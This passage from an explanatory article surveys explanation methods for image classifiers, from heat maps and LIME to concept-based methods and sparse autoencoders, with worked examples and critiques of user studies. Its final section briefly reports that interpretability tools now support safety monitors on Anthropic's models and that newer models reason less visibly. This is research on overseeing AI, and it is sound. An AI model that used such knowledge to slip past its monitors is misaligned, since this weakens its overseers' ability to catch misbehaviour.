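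It is also unclear why Grad-CAM did better. Its colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, whereas LIME's photograph was faint and Guided Backpropagation's maps had none behind them. All participants saw the original photograph above the map, but the LIME and Guided Backpropagation groups had to work harder to match the two. Everyone saw maps, so the study can't show whether any of them was better than no map. Error rates of 37 to 40 per cent are not far from the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

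### Clearer maps from a different network

Developers can change the network instead of the attribution method. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) used adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered slightly to make it fail. Gradient maps from a network trained this way tend to concentrate on fewer pixels. The researchers also tried adding a step that blurs the network's internal feature maps.

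They asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate gradient maps of 20 pictures for each of the three networks. The pictures came from two standard collections, one of clothing and one of animals and vehicles.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sufficient information to understand the model's decision" (out of 5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
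| Trust in the classification (out of 5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Share who found its maps the most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy on clothing | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy on animals and vehicles | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Faithfulness on clothing (higher is better) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness on animals and vehicles (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Trust rose by about a point while accuracy fell by about ten percentage points. The faithfulness scores, measured by removing pixels, hardly changed. The students apparently responded to how the maps looked. They called the ordinary network's maps "too noisy" and praised the blurred network's maps for matching the object better.

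The students may have been right to trust the networks. Adversarial training made the networks much harder to fool with altered images, which is an advantage where somebody might tamper with the input. But the students couldn't have learned this from the maps.

The ratings show that the students found the clearer maps easier to look at, which matters because people can't use a map they can't make out. But the ratings can't show that the students understood the networks better, because nobody asked them to predict an answer or find a fault. In the study by Kares and colleagues, people's abilities differed even though their ratings did not. Here, the clearer maps could have received better ratings without improving the students' abilities.

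### How much faithfulness people need

A heat map that would look the same for any network is no better than a placebo for someone who wants to learn about a particular model. If the map does depend on the model, a rough one may be enough. Grad-CAM's coarse maps, for example, were the most useful ones for the husky classifier. Similarly, some studies in Müller's review found that distorting heat maps had little effect on performance.

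Someone who wants to learn about the picture may not need a faithful map. If a map highlights the spot that distinguishes two butterflies, a student benefits even if the network relied on the antennae.

The clearest evidence that a faithful explanation is not enough comes from the linear classifier of hotel reviews that Arora and colleagues tested. A list of its word weights is completely faithful to the model, yet seeing the weights hardly improved people's predictions of its decisions. A better attribution method could not have helped, because people would still have had to add up the weights of all the words in the review.

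## Can explanations be built from parts of the input that people recognise?

Several methods score whole regions or parts of a picture instead of single pixels, so viewers do not have to assemble the parts themselves. However, somebody has to decide what the parts are, and the regions that software cuts out may not match either the parts that people recognise or the parts that the model uses.

### LIME

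LIME, the method that revealed the snow behind the wolves, begins by cutting a photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. A standard segmentation program does the cutting without using the model. LIME then explains one decision in four steps:

1. Make many copies of the photograph and replace a random selection of superpixels with grey in each one.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the probability of the class in question.
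3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original photograph and σ controls how quickly the weight falls. Copies that resemble the original count the most.
4. Select a small number of superpixels and fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which superpixels are visible. The fit minimises the weighted sum of the squared errors.

The relevance score of a superpixel is its weight in the linear model. The examples in *Why Should I Trust You?* use ten superpixels, and explaining one decision of a large image network took about ten minutes.

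A photograph with only two superpixels, a dog's head and some grass, is enough to show what the fit can miss. Suppose the model gives these probabilities for "dog", and all four copies count equally:

| Visible | Model | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Head and grass | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Head only | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Grass only | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The linear model gives the head a score of 0.6 and the grass a score of 0.2, but the grass adds 0.4 when the head is visible and nothing when the head is hidden. The 0.2 is the average of these two effects and matches neither. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may be unfaithful if the model being explained is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and showing users the result.

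"Why Should I Trust You?" also concedes that superpixels cannot explain some model behaviour. It gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Every superpixel has the sepia tone, so hiding some of them doesn't reveal that the tone mattered.

### How the choice of unit changes the answer

Even if every pixel has a correct score, the most important region can depend on how the software combines the scores. Suppose a photograph consists of an animal's ear and a background:

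| | Ear | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels | 10 | 100 |
| Score of each pixel | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Total score | 3 | 5 |
| Average score | 0.3 | 0.05 |

The background has the higher total score, which measures how much of the class score came from a region, but the ear has the higher average score, which measures how concentrated the evidence was. Viewers who are shown only the "most relevant region" can't tell which score was used to choose it.

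The totals also depend on where the segmentation program draws the borders. If it divides the background into 50 pixels of sky and 50 of grass, each has a total of 2.5, and the ear now has the highest total, even though neither the model nor any pixel's score has changed.

### A dictionary of parts

A group at the University of Naples Federico II has developed explanations from middle-level features because its members think pixel scores leave viewers too much to interpret. Their first method describes a picture with a learned dictionary of parts. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues introduced it in *Explaining classification systems using sparse dictionaries* (2019) and developed it further in *Middle-Level Features for the Explanation of Classification Systems by Sparse Dictionary Methods* (2020).

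The entries in the dictionary are small pictures called atoms. An algorithm learns them from many examples, so that adding up a few weighted atoms approximately reproduces any of the examples:

x ≈ Vh = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₖvₖ

Here x is the picture, v₁ to vₖ are the atoms, and h₁ to hₖ are their weights. The algorithm, non-negative matrix factorisation, allows no negative numbers in the atoms or the weights. Atoms therefore can't cancel each other out, which makes them more likely to look like parts, such as a pen stroke or a sleeve.

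The researchers learned 200 atoms from small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and did the same for pictures of clothes. Since some atoms were nearly identical, the 2020 version grouped similar ones and kept 25. To explain why a classifier assigned a picture to class c, the software searches for the weights that maximise

log P(c | Vh) − λ₁‖Vh − x‖² + λ₂S(h)

The first term rewards combinations of atoms that the classifier would also assign to c. The second penalises combinations that differ from the original picture, and the third rewards the use of few atoms. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. (The 2020 paper prints a plus sign before the second term, which would reward bad copies. The 2019 paper has the minus sign.)

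The explanation consists of the five atoms with the largest weights. For a handwritten 4, they show a horizontal line crossing a vertical one. The software can also repeat the search for a class that the classifier did not choose. When the researchers asked why the 4 was not a 9, the atoms included a line across the top, which would have closed the loop.

Whether the atoms look like parts depends on the settings. With very low sparsity, no atom stood out from the others. Apicella and colleagues warn that too much sparsity can reduce the atoms to clouds of dots. The dictionary also depends on the pictures used to learn it, which should overlap to some extent with the classifier's training data.

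A more basic weakness is that the search finds a picture the classifier would assign to the same class, which may not show why it assigned the original picture to that class. Apicella and colleagues later made a similar criticism, arguing that methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs lack information about how the model arrived at a particular answer. The objection applies to LIME as well as to their own dictionary method.

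### Passing relevance on to the parts

The group's general method therefore uses the inside of the classifier. It needs an encoder, which describes a picture by a list of numbers with one number for each middle-level feature, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from those numbers. The procedure is:

1. Encode the picture x as a list of numbers h.
2. Decode h to get an approximate copy, D(h).
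3. Calculate the residual r = x − D(h), which is whatever the copy lacks, and add it back.
4. Join the decoder to the classifier M, so that they form one network with h as its input and M(D(h) + r) as its output.
5. Use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to pass the class score back through the classifier to the pixels, and then through the decoder to the features.

Adding the residual ensures that the classifier receives exactly the original picture. Another attribution method can replace LRP if it works on both networks.

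The two-input network from the first section shows what happens in the last step. For the input (1, 3), LRP gave the two inputs scores of 2 and 3. Suppose a dictionary contains the atoms (1, 1) and (0, 1). The input is then one copy of the first atom plus two copies of the second:

(1, 3) = 1 × (1, 1) + 2 × (0, 1)

Only the first atom contributes to x₁, so it gets all of that input's relevance, which is 2. The value of x₂ is 3, of which 1 comes from the first atom and 2 from the second, so the first atom gets 1 of that input's relevance of 3 and the second gets 2. The first atom's total relevance is 3 and the second's is 2. A different dictionary would give a different explanation of the same decision.

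If the dictionary contained only the first atom, the copy would be (1, 1) and the residual would be (0, 2). The residual acts as a bias in the decoder, and biases absorb relevance, so it would absorb 2 of the 5 units and leave 3 for the atom.

If a classifier relies on a copyright tag that the features cannot describe, the tag's relevance stays in the residual and is not assigned to any feature. It would make sense to show users the residual's share of the relevance, because a large share would be a sign that the features had missed something.

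### Regions, nested regions and whole-picture properties

Apicella and colleagues tried three versions of the general method on the VGG16 network. They used photographs of animals and vehicles from the STL-10 collection and portraits from the Aberdeen collection. A retrained version of the network classified the portraits as male or female.

In the flat version, a segmentation program cuts the picture into regions, and the decoder puts them back together. Every region has the value 1 in the code, and there is no residual because the regions cover the whole picture. Each pixel belongs to one region, so under the basic LRP rule a region's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. This favours large regions, such as the background, which has a total of 5.

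The hierarchical version divides the picture into regions at several levels of detail, with each large region made up of smaller ones. The group first tested this on pictures of birds and cars (Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, 2021) and later used three levels. The decoder has a layer for each level, so LRP scores the large and small regions in a single pass. The software picks the most relevant large region, then the most relevant smaller region inside it, and so on.

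Two mistakes show how this could help. The network labelled a dog in a wig "poodle", and the selected regions suggested that the wig was responsible. It labelled a cat "bow tie", and the regions suggested that the position of the cat's head near a shirt collar caused the error. The researchers did not test either guess, for example by removing the wig.

The third version uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress pictures into a few numbers and rebuild the pictures from them. The researchers trained one on the portraits, with ten numbers for each face. A single number can affect the whole face, so in principle it can represent a property with no particular position, which a heat map cannot show.

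However, the numbers aren't labelled, so the software shows what the most relevant ones represent by changing them one at a time and displaying the resulting faces. In the published examples, the length and style of the hair seem to change. Viewers still have to work out from the faces which property is changing, and changing one number may alter several properties at once.

### The comparison with LIME

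Apicella and colleagues compared the flat and hierarchical versions with LIME in a form of the deletion test that replaces whole regions with random noise. The result is the average fall in the class score:

A = (1 ÷ (L + 1)) × Σ [f(x⁰) − f(xᵏ)]

where the sum runs from k = 0 to L, x⁰ is the intact picture, xᵏ is the picture after k steps, and f is the score. The researchers averaged this over all the pictures. A higher number means that the method ranked the regions better.

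| Method | Animals and vehicles (100 pictures) | Portraits (50 pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.042 | 0.014 |
| Flat regions | 0.598 | 0.571 |
| Nested regions | 0.732 | 0.661 |

LIME's results are surprisingly poor for a method that itself works by hiding regions and recording the output. The paper's conclusion describes the two methods' performance as "comparable", which is hard to reconcile with a more than tenfold difference. The set-up may have put LIME at a disadvantage, so the exact size of the gap deserves little weight.

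The variational autoencoder scored 0.595. The researchers rightly did not compare it with LIME, because adding noise to one of the numbers the autoencoder uses to represent a face can change the whole face, while LIME's regions cover only part of a picture.

The papers on the dictionaries and the general method report no tests with people. In 2019, the group was planning to test how people perceive and interpret the explanations. The 2020 paper on dictionaries acknowledges that there is no standard criterion for whether people can understand an atom. So the evidence that these explanations are easy to understand consists of examples that the researchers judged themselves.

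Apicella and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a Bedlington terrier with people around it. The general method highlighted the dog's face, as LRP did, while LIME gave a different result. The researchers consider their own explanations closer to what a person would expect from a classifier. But if the network had relied on the people in the picture, an explanation that highlighted the dog's face would have been wrong.

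### ShapBPT: regions that the software can divide further

If LIME's segmentation program draws a bad border, no later step can correct it. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) proposes regions that the software can keep dividing where the model's outputs suggest more detail is useful.

ShapBPT first builds a tree of regions without using the model. Every pixel starts as its own region. The software repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

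(colour range)² × area × √perimeter

where all three quantities describe the merged region. This favours small, compact regions of similar colour. The merging continues until one region covers the whole picture, and the software keeps a record of every merge.

It then works back down the tree, this time using the model. When it divides a region into two parts, it scores each part by averaging its effect with the other part visible and with the other part hidden. Suppose the class score is 0.9 for the whole picture, 0.7 if only the animal is visible, 0.1 if only the background is visible, and 0 if everything is hidden:

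Animal: ½ × (0.7 − 0) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75

Background: ½ × (0.1 − 0) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.15

The scores add up to 0.9. The software next divides the region with the highest total score, here the animal, and repeats this step until it has used a fixed number of model runs, such as 100 or 1,000. Finally, it draws the map by dividing each region's score equally among its pixels, so a region's brightness depends on its average score per pixel rather than its total.

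Colour is important for drawing the borders. In a test on 100 photographs, leaving colour out of the formula lowered the best match between the maps and hand-drawn outlines of the objects by 24.4 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent for leaving out the perimeter.

Rashid and colleagues also compared ShapBPT with a version of SHAP that divides pictures into rectangles. They used an artificial model whose output was the share of an object's pixels that were visible, so they knew the correct explanation. With the same number of model runs, ShapBPT did better on every measure. They call this test fully unbiased, but it suits a method whose regions follow the outlines of objects, and a real network might rely on the background or only a small part of the object.

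### MorphoSHAP: shapes with names

Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) argue in *MorphoSHAP* that changing the units used to build an explanation changes the explanation, so designers should treat the choice of units as a central decision. They use shapes with simple descriptions as units, such as "small circle" or "large rectangle".

The software finds these shapes by examining the picture at each level of brightness. It marks connected areas that are brighter or darker than that level and fills any holes in them. For example, a dark pupil in the white of an eye produces two shapes, the pupil and the whole eye with the pupil filled in. Any two shapes are either separate or one is inside the other. The software limits the number of shapes by discarding those that overlap too much with ones it has already kept.

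Each shape gets one of eight size labels, according to how much of the picture it covers, and a label for its geometry. In the simpler of two labelling methods, a shape more than 2.5 times as long as it is wide is "elongated", and a nearly round one is a "circle". The number of corners identifies triangles, rectangles and other polygons, and everything else is "complex". The other method uses a small neural network trained on artificial shapes.

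MorphoSHAP then replaces random selections of shapes with grey and uses SHAP to estimate each shape's score. A template turns the highest scores into a sentence describing the shapes that mainly support the prediction, such as a large complex structure and a small circular one.

Scores are harder to interpret when one shape contains another. Suppose the eye and its pupil are both among the units, and the network relies only on the pupil, which adds 0.8 to the class score. Showing the whole eye also shows the pupil, so either shape adds 0.8 if it is shown first and nothing if it is shown second. SHAP averages over the two orders and gives each shape 0.4. On the heat map, a pixel's value is the sum of the scores of the shapes that contain it, so the pupil has 0.8 and the white of the eye has 0.4, even though the white contributed nothing.

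Prabhakaran and colleagues compared the method with others on five collections of pictures and three networks. These are the average results for two of the collections:

| Method | Photographs: insertion | Photographs: deletion | Satellite images: insertion | Satellite images: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP with superpixels | 0.736 | 0.223 | 0.616 | 0.364 |
| ShapBPT | 0.792 | 0.175 | 0.633 | 0.330 |
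| MorphoSHAP | 0.876 | 0.126 | 0.885 | 0.116 |

Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better, so MorphoSHAP appears to be the most faithful method. But the tests added or removed each method's own units. Removing one of MorphoSHAP's shapes can erase a third of the picture, which may lower the class score quickly even if MorphoSHAP ranks the shapes poorly. A fairer test would remove the same number of pixels at each step for every method.

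The units strongly affect these measurements. When the researchers changed the boundaries between the size levels, the insertion score ranged from 0.737 to 0.898. The appendix describes the size levels in one place as only labels, added after the software has found the shapes, and in another as affecting the size and number of the shapes. The second description fits the results better.

The names are not fully reliable either. On 493 photographs of traffic signs, the software found and correctly named the sign's shape 74.4 per cent of the time with the trained labeller and 57.0 per cent of the time with the simple rules. Summaries of whole classes are less certain still. The paper says in one place that rectangles were the leading shape for 46.2 per cent of street signs, but its table gives 10 per cent. Prabhakaran and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well when a network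 relies on fine textures, such as fur.

### Should the parts come from the model?

All these methods get the parts from something other than the model: a segmentation program, a dictionary, an autoencoder or a rule about colour or brightness. The model may not use those parts. A network might respond to the edge where an ear meets the sky, which a segmentation program would split between two regions, or to a texture that many regions share. The regions would still get scores, but none would correspond to what the network responded to.

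Apicella and colleagues see independence from the model as an advantage. They argue that extracting concepts from the classifier itself, as other methods do, can create a "short-circuit", because the concepts used to explain the classifier are then closely tied to it. For example, if a network has learned to treat wolves and snow as one pattern, a unit taken from the network may combine them, and somebody who names that unit "wolf" will miss the fault.

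That is a good reason to check units taken from a model, but not to avoid them. An explanation of a model ought to depend on the model, and taking a unit from the network does not make the explanation true by definition. Researchers can still remove the corresponding part of the picture to see whether the output changes, and ask people what they think the unit shows.

People also may not recognise independent units. A superpixel may contain half an ear and some sky, and the numbers in an autoencoder have no obvious meaning. Independent units are more clearly useful for comparisons. If two networks classify the same photograph, scores for the same regions show where the networks differ, whereas units taken from each network might not match. Dictionary atoms and named shapes also allow comparisons between photographs, which is difficult with superpixels because every photograph has its own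 set.

The objection is more serious for some questions than for others. A doctor who wants to know whether the evidence for a diagnosis came from inside or outside the lung can use an outline of the lung, even if no unit in the network corresponds to it. But the outline isn't enough for a developer who wants to know what the network recognised inside the lung.

ShapBPT partly answers the objection because it uses the model's outputs to decide which regions to divide. This can correct a region that is too large, but it cannot turn a texture, a colour tone or the relation between two distant parts into a single unit. Repeating the explanation with different borders is an easy precaution for methods that rely on one fixed segmentation. If the ear ranks first only when the background is split in two, its rank reflects the segmentation more than the network.

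## Can explanations name what the model recognised?

Researchers can build explanations from the network's internal activity instead of from pieces of the picture. Given a photograph, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations. A concept is a pattern in these numbers that corresponds, or is meant to correspond, to something people can recognise, such as stripes or a wheel. The activations can also contain patterns for things a segmentation program would not cut out, such as the edge between an ear and the sky.

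Concept-based explanations are meant to show which property of a highlighted part mattered to the model, which heat maps cannot do. Their success depends on how a method finds the patterns it uses as concepts and how people learn what each pattern stands for.

### Concept activation vectors

TCAV, the method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, starts with a concept that the user has in mind. Someone who wants to know whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras would proceed as follows:

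1. Collect photographs of striped things, along with some random photographs. Some of the published experiments used only 30 pictures of a concept, found with a search engine.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

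Moving a photograph's activations a little way along v makes them more like those of striped things. The concept's influence on the decision is the directional derivative, which is the rate at which the class score changes during this move:

S = lim (h(a + εv) − h(a)) ÷ ε = ∇h(a) · v, as ε goes to 0

where a is the list of activations and h is the rest of the network, which turns them into the score for "zebra". This is sensitivity analysis with a concept in place of a pixel. Suppose the layer has two units, v is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one photograph is (2, −1). Then S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards stripes raises the score. For a photograph with the gradient (0.5, −1), S is −0.5, and the same step lowers it.

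The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so the user repeats the training, typically 500 times, with new random photographs each time. The user keeps the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. On two widely used networks, the method confirmed that red matters for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

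The score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, not its size, so it can hide how much a concept matters. A concept with a sensitivity of 0.001 on every photograph gets the maximum score of 1, while one with a sensitivity of 5 on 90% of them gets 0.9.

Sensitivity also doesn't show that a decision depended on the concept. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) therefore erase concepts from the model's activations and check whether its answer changes. They look for the smallest set of concepts that preserves the answer when they erase all the others, and for the smallest set whose erasure changes it. "Harbour" alone was enough to preserve the answer for some photographs of ships, as was "forest" for some photographs of deer. A developer might want to investigate both results, since neither concept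 is part of the object. The method is imperfect because erasing one concept can also change the strength of others.

### ACE: concepts from groups of segments

TCAV can test only the concepts that somebody thinks of. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, proposed a method called ACE that finds candidates for a class automatically:

1. Cut about 50 photographs of the class into segments at three resolutions, to capture textures, parts and whole objects.
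2. Enlarge each segment to the network's normal input size, run the network on it and record the activations in a late layer.
3. Group segments with similar activations. Each group is a candidate concept.
4. Discard segments that are far from the centre of their group.
5. Rank the groups by their TCAV scores.

For photographs of basketball, the players' jerseys ranked above the ball. The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked, which would explain the ranking.

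They also pasted pieces of each class's four top concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they examined, the network recognised the class in more than 80 per cent of these images. Random guessing among its 1,000 classes would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. For classes such as "zebra", the concepts were therefore enough for the network to recognise the class, however they were arranged. This is stronger evidence than the TCAV ranking because it comes from running the network on the concepts themselves.

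The fourth step could discard something a developer needs to see. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of ACE removing grass as irrelevant when it appears in only one photograph of a police van. ACE might also remove a hospital tag that appears in only a few X-rays. The researchers also acknowledge that the segmentation can produce pieces that are meaningless or contain several things.

TCAV and ACE both remain in use. *FastCAV* (2025) offers a faster way to compute concept vectors and shows that the two methods give similar explanations when they use it.

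### CRAFT: activations as sums of concepts

ACE assigns each segment to a single group, although a piece of a photograph may contain several concepts. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, instead describe each piece as a sum of concepts. The method starts with four steps:

1. Collect the photographs that the network assigned to a class, including those it got wrong. Leaving out the mistakes could hide the network's biases.
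2. Take random rectangular crops of these photographs and enlarge them. ACE surrounds its segments with a plain filling, which can itself affect the activations. Many modern networks see cropped pictures during training, so crops should disturb them less.
3. Record the activations of a late layer in a table A, with one row for each crop. After a ReLU, none of these numbers is negative.
4. Find two smaller tables, U and W, that have no negative entries and approximately reproduce A:

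A ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of W is a concept, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains. Suppose a layer has three units and the concepts are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). A crop with the activations (4, 3, 3) then contains two parts of the first concept and one part of the second:

(4, 3, 3) = 2 × (2, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 3, 1)

CRAFT uses the same factorisation that Apicella and colleagues used for their dictionary of parts, but applies it to activations instead of pixels. It shows what a concept stands for by displaying the crops that contain the most of that concept. For the class "chain saw", the concepts seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

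Some concepts look jumbled because a network's late layers tend to merge everything that belongs to the same class. CRAFT can split such a concept by taking the 10 per cent of crops where it is strongest and factorising again, using their activations from an earlier layer, where the patterns are still separate. Users can repeat this until they understand the pieces.

To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the class score Y. It does this many times. The total Sobol index of concept i is

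Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all random numbers except Mᵢ)] ÷ Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when only concept i's random number, Mᵢ, can vary. If Y = 3M₁ + M₂, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If the class score needs both concepts, as in Y = M₁M₂, each index is about 0.57. These add up to more than 1 because each includes the concepts' joint effect.

In tests on more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of Sobol index lowered the class score faster than removing them in order of TCAV score. But a Sobol index is based on variance, which has no sign, so a concept that counts strongly against a class also gets a high index. And because UWᵀ only approximates the activations, no concept includes anything the network used that the approximation leaves out.

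The last step locates each concept in a photograph. The software calculates how much of the concept the photograph contains, then applies an attribution method such as Grad-CAM to that amount instead of the class score. This requires the derivative of the factorisation's result with respect to the activations. Fel and colleagues obtain it by implicit differentiation, which finds how the solution of an optimisation problem changes with its inputs without retracing every step of the search. The viewer gets a separate heat map for each concept, along with the example crops.

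### Concept relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives every internal unit a relevance score on its way back to the pixels, but the final heat map adds all their effects together. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, keep them apart. They usually treat each channel, meaning one of a layer's feature maps, as a concept. Their method divides relevance as LRP does, but only the chosen units pass it down, and the other units in that layer pass down nothing. The two-input network from the first section shows the effect. For the input (3, 1), its hidden units had the values 7 and 2, and LRP gave all 9 units of relevance to x₁:

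| Relevance that passes through | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Both hidden units (ordinary LRP) | 9 | 0 |
| h₁ only | 6 | 1 |
| h₂ only | 3 | −1 |

The ordinary scores suggest that x₂ played no part. In fact, it counted towards the output through h₁ and against it through h₂.

A map for one channel doesn't show what the channel stands for, so Achtibat and colleagues add example pictures. While researchers usually show the pictures that activate a channel most, Achtibat and colleagues choose the ones in which the channel was most relevant to the output, because a channel can be active without helping the decision. In one network, four channels responded to buttons and keys. In a photograph of a remote control, two channels for round buttons had positive relevance for "remote control", while one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance, although it was also active. For a photograph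 of a laptop, the signs were almost reversed.

### One bird, two explanations

Achtibat and colleagues give both kinds of explanation for a photograph that a network correctly labelled "Northern Flicker", a kind of woodpecker. The heat map is brightest on the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. A viewer can see what the bright area covers, but can't tell whether the colour or the shape mattered, or how the head compares with the feathers. The viewer also learns little about how the network recognises flickers in particular, because the heat maps highlighted the head or upper body of almost every bird, whatever its species.

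Concept relevance propagation divides the same decision among several channels. The researchers named the most relevant ones after looking at the example pictures:

| Name given to the concept | Where it appears in the photograph |
|---|---|
| "Dots" (two channels) | Torso |
| "Elongated dots and stripes" | Wings |
| "Red spot" | Head, and less prominently the tail |
| "Black eyes" | Head |

Adding up the pixel scores for each concept gives its contribution, and the dotted texture contributed most. A reader would be unlikely to guess this from the heat map, where the head is bright. The dots cover much of the body, so their total can be large even if each pixel's score is small.

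The examples also help show which property mattered. All the examples for the "red spot" channel are red, which suggests that the network used the colour of the stripe. The network also detected red in the tail feathers, which the heat map gave viewers no reason to check. The viewer now has a list of properties, with their positions and approximate weights. Any rule about flickers inferred from "red" is still a guess, which someone could test by recolouring the stripe.

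### ConEx: concepts proposed by a language model

With CRAFT and concept relevance propagation, people have to name the concepts after the software has found them. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, start with the names:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, lists visual attributes of each class. For golden retrievers, its suggestions included "floppy ears", "black nose" and "friendly expression".
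2. A segmentation program that accepts text finds each attribute in photographs of the class. The software keeps attributes that appear in at least 15 per cent of the photographs and whose regions overlap sufficiently with the object.
3. For each remaining attribute, the software takes 100 segments that show it and 100 that show other attributes. The concept vector is the difference between their average activations.
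4. For a new photograph, the software compares the activations at each position with the concept vector. This gives a presence map, with values from 0 to 1.
5. It uses LRP to calculate how relevant the channels associated with the concept were at each position, and multiplies the two maps:

importance = presence × relevance

A yellow beak with a presence of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.1 gets an importance of only 0.09, because the network detected the beak but hardly used it. A presence of 0.8 and a relevance of 0.7 give an importance of 0.56. ConEx can also combine all the concepts' maps into one. It weights each concept by how far the probability of the class falls when it blacks out that concept's region.

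ConEx's combined maps did slightly better than the next-best method in the deletion and insertion tests. On one network and a large collection of photographs, the insertion scores were 59.1 for ConEx, 58.0 for the next-best method and 54.8 for Grad-CAM. This comparison may favour ConEx, since its weights come from blacking out regions and recording the output, which is close to what the deletion test measures.

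A bigger problem is that the vocabulary is unlikely to include background cues, such as snow behind a wolf or a copyright tag beside a horse. A language model generates attributes likely to distinguish a class, and the overlap rule favours those on the object itself. If the network relies on the snow, an explanation that mentions only ears and fur is wrong, and it may look more convincing than an accurate heat map. Elisha and colleagues, however, present it as an advantage that meaningful concepts may reduce the influence of backgrounds and other spurious correlations on explanations.

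ConEx also can't yet locate concepts in the decisions of vision transformers. These networks mix information from all the patches of a picture, so an activation at one position doesn't reflect only that part of the picture. For transformers, the method can only rank the concepts that matter to a class as a whole.

### Learned features in current models

A single unit may respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous example, a unit in an early image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units and so spreads each concept over several of them.

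A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to separate these concepts. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe how it works for vision models:

z = σ(W₁(e − b) + c)

ê = W₂z + b

Here e is the list of activations for one patch of a picture, z is a longer list of learned features, σ is a function such as ReLU, and b and c are constants. Training adjusts the weights so that the copy ê stays close to e while only a few features in z are active at a time. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the activations, much like a concept in CRAFT. The two methods differ mainly in scale. CRAFT finds a few concepts in one class, whereas a sparse autoencoder usually learns from many kinds of pictures and has more features than the layer has units.

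In language models, researchers have also traced how such features influence one another. They use transcoders, a related kind of network that learns to reproduce what a component of the model does with its input. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes replacing the components of GPT-2, an older language model, with transcoders and then looking for the features that together produce a behaviour.

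Anthropic applied this approach to its Claude 3.5 Haiku model in 2025. Each prompt gets an attribution graph, in which the points are active features and the arrows show how much each feature contributed to the next, up to the word the model produced. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, then to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A heat map of the prompt could have highlighted "Dallas" and "capital", but relevance scores for the input words couldn't have shown the Texas step because "Texas" wasn't in the prompt.

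However, the connections in the weights can be misleading. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that features share a limited number of channels inside the model, so two features can have a strong connection even if they never work together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many strong connections joined features that were never active together across millions of words and word pieces. A graph for one prompt includes only active features, but anyone who reads the weights as a general description of the model has to find and ignore these connections.

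### After the change of priorities at Anthropic

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work by breaking them down into understandable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining models fully has proved difficult, while the need for practical tools has grown. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less about how they reached an answer. The team also investigates why models have behaved badly, which often depends on what was happening inside them at the time.

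Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith and seven colleagues describe a "strategic pivot" from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring the results.

Both teams still work on looking inside models. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson still called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool" in *Circuits Updates* and proposed a new version. Much of the newer work at Anthropic translates activations directly into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that lists words for the concepts in a model's intermediate layers. Its calculations use LRP, the old method for making heat maps. According to Lindsey, some of the monitors that Anthropic runs on its models now rely on tools that put internal activity into words, but these tools are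 not reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

### When one concept contains several patterns

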